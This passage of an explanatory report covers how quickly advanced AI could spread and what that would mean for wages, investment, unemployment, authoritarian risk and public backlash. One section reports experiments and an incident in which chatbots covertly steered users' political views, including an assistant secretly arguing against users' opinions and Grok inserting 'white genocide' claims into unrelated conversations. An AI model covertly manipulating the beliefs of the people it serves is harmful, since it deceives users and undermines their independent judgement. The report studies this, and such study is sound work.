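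To show what such a pace would mean for governments, they imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In this compressed century, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

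People would still think at the same speed, and elections and court cases would take as long as they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but someone would still have to understand the advice and agree to act on it.

Rapid invention would matter less if AI took decades to spread, as electricity did. AI Futures Project expects it to spread much faster, because people can give an AI instructions in ordinary language. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electricity, but an office can send an AI agent the same emails and documents it would send a new employee. People can also adopt AI before their institutions do. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, at a time when hospitals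 still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis.

Delaying adoption may also make the eventual adjustment more abrupt. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a firm that waits two years before adopting it will start with a system that can do tasks 64 times as long as it could have at the outset. The firm then has to adjust in one step instead of several. If a recession or an aggressive competitor pushed many firms to adopt AI at once after such a delay, a long period of slow diffusion could end abruptly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes a related point about governments that rely on keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. A breakthrough that made models cheap to train could defeat the restrictions all at once, and the damage would be worse if society had not used the time to strengthen its defences.

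### How the two sides answer each other

AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, such as courts and hospitals, when the least cautious will determine how quickly AI changes society. In its scenario, three groups matter most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their newest models for their own research, and few rules prevent this. If these groups adopted AI quickly, they could upset the balance of power before most of the economy had adopted it.

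This is a good answer to the claim that all important effects must wait for general diffusion, but bottlenecks inside an organisation remain. Programmers are among the boldest users of AI and easily fitted it into their existing work, yet their releases rose by only 30%.

The two sides also disagree about whether the need for real-world experience sets a firm limit. AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The decades spent developing self-driving cars may therefore reflect how inefficiently present AI learns more than how much experience driving requires. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough will make AI learn efficiently at everything. Teenage drivers show that much faster learning is possible, but not that AI companies are close to achieving it.

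Narayanan and Kapoor have been less consistent about AI that improves itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their thesis holds even for such AI, because the benefits and risks come when people deploy it. But Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote in November 2025 with members of AI Futures Project, quotes them admitting that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This seems right, because a system that could learn any job as well as the best people could also take over the checking, planning and reorganising that now slow diffusion.

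Kapoor and Narayanan predict gradual effects on jobs because they expect AI to diffuse slowly. They accept that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator. For misuse, they rely on society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, and they say that governments have so far invested too little in it. A slow economic transformation could therefore coincide with a sudden wave of attacks.

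### Observations that would tell them apart

In their joint essay in Asterisk, both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so test scores will not settle the dispute. Both also expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

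Some of this agreement is already out of date. AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. When they wrote the essay, the members of AI Futures Project had median forecasts between 2030 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything at least as well as the best people. They have since moved those forecasts a good deal earlier, so the two sides now probably expect different things before 2029.

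Progress on open-ended work would be an early sign. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the papers within a year or two, research would have lost one of the main steps that still keep it to a human pace.

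Software could provide another sign. If AI starts to do the reviewing and planning as well as the coding, releases should begin to catch up with commits, and people should spend more time using new software. If the gap between commits and releases stays as wide through several more generations of models, human bottlenecks are probably as hard to remove as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. A third sign would be hospitals, courts or banks letting AI make important decisions without a person checking each one, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest there.

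The clearest test would be the arrival of AI that can do nearly all human work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys such a system before about 2035. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. National output and productivity figures would also be hard to dispute, but that evidence would come last, because an economy can grow quickly only after firms have adopted AI widely. By then, governments would have little time left to prepare.

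## Jobs, wages and financial markets

Widespread adoption of AI could raise wages for years before it lowers them, so rising pay would not rule out a later fall. Whether wages fall depends on how fast machines take over tasks and how fast firms build up the capital that makes the remaining human work valuable. Financial markets could cause problems sooner, because investors have already spent heavily in expectation of AI revenue that may arrive late or not at all.

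### How automation raises wages and then lowers them

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks and orders them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding up figures needs little computation, while walking over rough ground needs much more. Machines can do every task up to the frontier of automation, which advances as computing improves, and only people can do the tasks beyond it.

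An economy needs all of its tasks done, much as a restaurant needs both cooking and washing-up, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. Output rises, and wages rise with it because human work is still scarce. But as machines take over more tasks, the same number of people are left with fewer to do. Eventually there are more people than the remaining tasks need, and some have to compete with machines. From then on, people can earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work.

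The formulas are short for one of the values that Korinek and Suh use for how easily tasks can replace one another, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the amount of capital per worker. If a worker without machines produces 1, output per worker Y and the wage w are

Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

w = (1 − Φ)² × Y²

These hold while labour is scarce, meaning that K is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Once labour is no longer scarce, the wage is 1, the same as a unit of capital earns.

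| Tasks machines can do | Output, 4 units of capital | Wage, 4 units of capital | Wage, 8 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With four units of capital, the wage peaks when machines can do about 55% of tasks. When they can do 80%, the wage is more than 60% below its peak, although output has kept growing. More capital can prevent this fall. If the capital stock doubles from four to eight while the automated share goes from 60% to 80%, the wage rises slightly, from 2.6 to 2.8. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

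Wages fall more abruptly in some simulated economies than in others. With one unit of capital and the same elasticity, the wage drops by just under a third as the automated share of tasks rises from 29% to 50%. Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy with ten units of capital and tasks that are much harder to substitute for one another. Wages there climb to a peak when machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before the share reaches 91%.

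In the long run, wages depend on whether any human tasks remain. Suppose tasks never run out and machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining ones each year. Wages then keep growing as long as that percentage is below the long-run growth rate of capital, which is 18% a year with Korinek and Suh's settings. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by about 2% a year. Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% a year, and above 18% they fall to the floor and stay there. No modern economy has built capital at close to 18% a year. If shortages of energy or savings held capital growth to 5%, automating more than 5% of the remaining tasks a year would lower wages.

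If there is a last task to automate, wages collapse by the time machines reach it, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in five. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. Wages in these simulations bottom out at about 64% below their starting level, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

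In the basic model, one representative household owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse. Most real households own little capital and would depend on redistribution. The model also leaves out unemployment, because workers can change tasks instantly. Other simplifications make it too pessimistic about wages. For example, labour could stay scarce after full automation became possible if people insisted on humans in enough jobs, such as judge or priest. AI that sped up invention could also raise wages. Scarce land or minerals would have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even when automation is slow enough that they would otherwise rise forever.

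### Britain's early industrial decades

In Britain, the first country to industrialise, the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He calls this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s. Over the rest of the century, wages grew faster than output per worker.

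Allen's explanation is similar to Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital accumulation. New machinery made capital more valuable and raised profits, and owners reinvested part of those profits. After several decades there was enough capital to raise demand for labour. Other historians put more weight on population growth and the wars with France. Gregory Clark's wage figures also show larger gains for workers in these years.

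The British precedent supports the idea that a country can grow richer for two generations while most workers gain little. It is less useful for predicting whether wages would then recover. British wages caught up because the machines of the time left most tasks to people, as in the simulation with a long tail of hard tasks, whereas AI that could do everything would leave people none.

### How much warning workers would get

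In METR's results, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. This suggests that AI may move quickly from failing at a task to succeeding, and that each improvement would let it do a new range of longer tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call this pattern a crashing wave and contrast it with a rising tide, in which AI improves at tasks of all lengths at the same time.

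A team at MIT FutureTech took 6,648 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. All involved some text, and GPT-4 had estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time they took. The team gave realistic examples of each task to five of 41 language models, and people with experience of the work rated the answers more than 60,000 times. About 60% of answers were usable without editing, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

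AI's success depended little on task length. An AI that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues estimate a steeper decline from METR's data, which would lower the rate from 60% to 34%. They suggest that METR's programming tasks are a different kind of work, with more definite right and wrong answers.

Progress on these tasks looks fast or slow depending on the measure. The length of task that AI completes at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend, but the failure rate takes between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which AI succeeds 60% of the time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. On tasks that take a person an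 hour and a half, it rose from 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will produce usable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, and better-than-average answers to 78–91%.

A rising tide gives people more time to prepare than a crashing wave. In a rising tide, a paralegal would see AI get half of the drafts right, then two-thirds, then nine in ten, over several years. In a crashing wave, AI might go from useless to excellent at the same work within a year. But a rising tide leaves workers few other jobs to move to, since a paralegal who retrained for another desk job would find AI improving there as well.

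Gradual progress in AI could cause sudden job losses. If AI gets 30% of its answers wrong, an employer needs someone to check them all. Once only 3% are wrong, checking a sample may be enough, and many employers could reach that point at about the same time. Wages may also be a poor warning sign, since in Korinek and Suh's model they can peak just before they fall.

The study probably overstates how much of a job AI can do, because every prompt contained all the information needed and answers were limited to 700 words. Real work often requires finding the information first. Mertens and colleagues also call their projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. But METR's study of Anthropic found faster progress in a period after the Mertens data end, which makes the upper bound less convincing.

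### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of AI in employment figures is among workers starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment had held steady. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at technology companies cannot easily explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work more than it assists it.

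The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses data up to June, reports a gap of 19%. The three-point difference between the two figures means little because their measures are worded differently, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily since August 2025. They still find no sign of widespread job losses.

The 19% gap is between young workers in exposed occupations and young workers in less exposed ones. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 105 in the less exposed occupations, it would be about 85 in the exposed ones. Part of the gap can therefore come from growth in less exposed occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that among home health aides, whose work AI hardly affects, employment has grown faster for the youngest workers than for older ones.

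Economists disagree about why entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI suffered most. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and higher rates also discourage hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why these jobs were hit hardest.

Evidence from Denmark is harder to answer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, firms that use it should have cut more of their jobs than other firms did. Employers might instead be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case hiring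 could recover if they turned out to be wrong. Karger and colleagues also cite work showing that pay has not fallen in sectors highly exposed to AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had some effect on early-career workers but small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole. They think most of the transition is still ahead. The age pattern and the widening gap make AI a likely contributor, but the Danish result is a good reason not to attribute the whole 19% to AI.

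### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants took eight hours on average. They forecast the American economy based on their own expectations about the future, and also assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

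| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

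Unemployment hardly moves in these forecasts because the official rate counts only people who are looking for work. People who stop looking lower the participation rate instead. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and attribute the loss of about 10 million workers by 2050 to AI. Economists still expect real median household income to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000 by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

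AI experts expect larger effects from the same technology than the economists do. Their median forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario are 5.3% growth, 8% unemployment and a 40% share of income for workers. Superforecasters are close to the economists on most measures but expect less inequality, with the richest tenth holding 75% of wealth.

These are mild forecasts for a world in which machines can do most work at a competitive price. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation on that scale could sharply lower wages and raise growth far above 3.5%. The economists expect slow adoption to spread the effects over decades. They also expect people to move into care and service jobs, which would rise from 46% of the labour force now to 57% by 2050. The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists are. Karger and colleagues pool their full distributions and find about a one in seven chance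 that labour force participation falls below 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known figures. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but people who accept an eight-hour survey may differ from those who decline in other ways. The survey also closed before most of the AI progress of 2026. But better evidence about AI progress might not change the forecasts much, because the economists disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive.

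*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers a wider range, modelling three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, workers' share of income drops from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper presents these paths as illustrations of what different speeds of automation would imply, not as forecasts.

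Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% more reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a similar figure from the LEAP panel in summer 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, with a one in ten chance of at least 10%.

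Faster growth might not make the transition easier. Among the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, the one with the fastest growth also has the highest unemployment, because workers lose jobs faster than they can find new ones in other occupations.

### If the investment boom breaks

AI could cause a financial crisis even if it displaced no workers. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) reports that American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of national output. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms.

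Investors will get this money back only if customers eventually pay enough for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year, and other companies earn money from the data centres through cloud services and advertising, but revenue would still have to grow a great deal to cover the spending. If it fell short, companies would cancel new buildings and chip orders, and the price of AI shares would fall. Households that owned the shares would feel poorer and spend less.

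Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimated these effects with the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. Spending on data centres had exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about three-quarters of the increase went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The buildout had therefore raised output by only about 0.3%. Together with the stock market boom, it had raised output by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

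Because the model is roughly symmetrical, a bust would take away about as much as the boom had added, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The economy is growing at over 2% a year, so this would be well short of a recession. The Federal Reserve could also offset some of the slowdown by cutting interest rates, particularly as Carollo and colleagues find that the boom has pushed up inflation through the prices of memory chips and other inputs.

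This estimate is probably too low for a severe bust. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the model has important limitations in how it treats the financial system and can understate the effects of shocks, partly because its numbers come from calm periods. Share prices also depend unusually heavily on a few companies. Seven account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out.

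Debt could turn a fall in prices into a wider crisis. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and later loses 30% of its value. An owner who borrowed $3 billion of the cost bears the whole loss, but one who borrowed $8 billion loses their entire $2 billion investment and the lenders lose the other $1 billion. Lenders who are unsure how much they have lost may stop lending to everyone else, as banks did in 2008. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly pay for data centres through debt structures that hide the risk, which makes such uncertainty more likely.

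In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that shares in AI-focused technology companies looked expensive on several measures. High share prices are a poor guide to when a correction will come, and AI investment kept growing for at least a year after the warning.

### If AI succeeds

Investors could also lose money if AI did everything its makers hope. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises the return on a given stock of capital until labour stops being scarce. Firms would compete to borrow for new machines, and people who expected to be much richer would have less reason to save, so interest rates would probably rise. Existing bonds would lose value because they pay the old, lower rate. A 30-year bond that pays 4% a year loses about 45% of its price if market rates rise to 8%. Pension funds,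 insurers and banks hold large amounts of long-term debt. Governments would also have to pay more on new borrowing.

Loans that depend on salaries would also be at risk. Banks normally treat a programmer or lawyer with a mortgage as a safe borrower, but if one in five cognitive workers lost their jobs, many of these loans would default at the same time. Banks could fail even while AI shares were reaching record highs. Central banks would find this harder to manage than an ordinary slump, because cutting interest rates in a booming economy could cause inflation.

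## Domestic politics and public trust

AI could unsettle a country's politics even if its economy were booming. Rulers might need their citizens less, which could concentrate power, or they might use AI to change what citizens believe. Citizens might also turn against AI and the people who build it. The evidence on concentrated power is mostly forecasts, with some observations from China. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in large experiments, and the public backlash has already begun.

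### Rulers who need fewer people

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and carry out orders, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Employees have a similar but weaker power over companies. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its staff objected. A government with automated police, or a company whose AI did most of the work, would need the cooperation of fewer people.

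Workers also have power because a government needs the wealth they produce. The essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that if most valuable production came to depend on chips, models and power stations, a government would have less economic reason to respond to a strike. It accepts that the current investment boom does not show that workers have become economically irrelevant.

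*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so have little incentive to look after their people. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by describing most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies spend much of their oil money on their citizens, whose bigger problem is that they have no way to remove their rulers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A country's existing institutions may therefore matter at least as much as where its revenue comes from.

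The best observed evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local unrest since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial recognition. Unrest led local governments to buy more of the technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. This shows AI helping an authoritarian government stay in power, but not turning a democracy into a dictatorship, which would first require someone to get past courts, elections and a free press.

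AI may also change who has influence inside a regime. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) suggests that a new source of wealth lets a leader bring in new allies and rely less on established party officials and officers. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state favours AI firms that follow Xi's priorities. Owners of these firms who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support, though Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

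The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from Wave 9 of its LEAP panel, in May and June 2026, of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian now, and the median expert expected about the same number. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of five or more. With China and Russia still authoritarian, a total of four would require two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) to become so. Panellists who expected higher totals argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

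A 25% chance of two such collapses implies that each of the eight countries has about a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, if their chances are equal and independent. At least one collapse would then be more likely than not. The recent record gives little support for figures that high. According to Democracy Without Borders, only seven countries changed category in the EIU's 2025 index, and five of them became more democratic. Only Angola became authoritarian, and it had not been a democracy before. Full democracies remained highly stable.

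EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) calls the United States a "glaring exception" to this stability, and other measures show a worse trend. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that the democratic gains made since 1978 have disappeared for the average person in the world. That measure weights countries by population, whereas a count of countries treats India and Malawi alike. But the decline began long before AI was capable enough to cause it. AI could make the decline worse, and forecasters may find it hard to separate AI's effect from the existing trend. The panel's figures do not separate them either, because an unchanged median for 2040 is compatible with a sizeable risk of democratic collapse even without rapid AI.

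The forecast is also conditional on rapid AI progress, which may not happen. Earlier surveys gave similar rapid scenarios a 14% to 23% chance by 2030. At those odds, rapid progress would contribute about four to six percentage points to the overall chance of two collapses. It would contribute far more if the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts are right. Slow adoption is another reason to doubt the forecast, because a government that still needs millions of teachers, nurses and engineers cannot ignore them all. The police and army are a partial exception, because a ruler could automate them while the rest of the economy still relied on people.

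Societies can reverse this process early on but may not be able to later. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends stronger unions, taxes that do not favour machines over workers, antitrust enforcement and electoral reform. These measures all need a government that still responds to voters, which is why *Position* calls for new taxes before the government's incentive to respond weakens. Once a ruler no longer needed workers or soldiers, citizens would have few means of forcing a change, and their loss of influence could become permanent.

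### Persuasion and shared facts

Elections protect citizens only if voters can form their own opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better than skilled people at changing those opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

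| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

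The AI was more persuasive mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

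AI could make voters less likely to argue from the same facts, but it can also correct false beliefs. Nine trials found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, so AI's effect on beliefs depends heavily on what its operator wants. No experiment has yet shown AI destroying a whole society's agreement about facts, so that danger remains a forecast.

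In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk about politics. Velez and colleagues built an assistant for 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against its users' views on a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

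Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The covert assistant had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to every group's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Low exposure only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using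 it.

Comparing 1 point with 21 exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point effect faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain. This estimate is rough because the two studies covered different topics and countries, but it suggests that persuasion matters most in the last days of a campaign.

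Together, the two studies imply that an election campaign with persuasive AI still has to get people to talk to it. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, according to company figures cited by Velez and colleagues. In a national poll that month, 10% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Because these people are seeking advice, a biased assistant could influence them more than the covert experiment suggests.

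Small effects can still decide close races. If a third of voters used one chatbot and it moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by two-thirds of a point. Joe Biden won Georgia and Arizona in 2020 by less than that. However, Velez and colleagues chose a subject that few Americans have firm views on, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The effects might also cancel out if rival campaigns had equally good AI, though a company that supplied both could still influence the result by choosing which positions its models argue for.

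Covert persuasion is fairly easy to reverse if someone detects it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and people quickly noticed. Outsiders can look for subtler changes by regularly asking chatbots the same questions. Opinions also drift back, but an election result normally stands for years. Trust in elections may also take longer to recover than opinions do.

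### Public backlash

In late September 2026, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the overall figure at 63% in February, so concern was widespread but not clearly growing.

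*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Some AI company leaders have called for a slowdown, but Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage.

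Data centres gave voters something specific to oppose. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that all but one went against data centres. Four Ohio communities banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing over $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

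These results exaggerate national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Some measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory. But opposition extended beyond those towns, and in an October poll 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

The votes were also about more than AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents said they would support a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. Companies could therefore win over some opponents by paying for the power stations and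 grid connections they need. This would do little to win over people who fear losing their jobs or want AI itself to slow down.

Local bans on data centers will probably not slow AI much on their own, since a developer can build in the next county. State governments could do more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data center construction. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility regulator for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue. Pro-AI groups spent millions of dollars on the elections with little effect.

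Even strong public opposition might delay AI by months rather than years. If it cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, while algorithms still became six times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year instead of thirtyfold. An advance that would have taken 12 months would then take about 15. The delay would be longer if researchers also had fewer chips for experiments, and shorter if companies moved construction abroad.

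Whether the backlash produces good policy depends on what governments restrict. A ban on large data centres does not make AI models safer, and it may push construction towards places with weaker environmental rules. Requiring data centres to cover the costs they impose on other electricity customers would address a real complaint directly. So would ending subsidies such as the Texas sales-tax exemption, which Ruddock says has a projected cost of $3.3 billion. In these cases public anger is useful because it forces companies and officials to deal with costs they had left to others.

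The votes are also evidence that AI has not yet made citizens powerless. AI companies still need land, electricity and permits, and voters can withhold all three. That power will last only as long as elected officials control construction and companies need to keep building.

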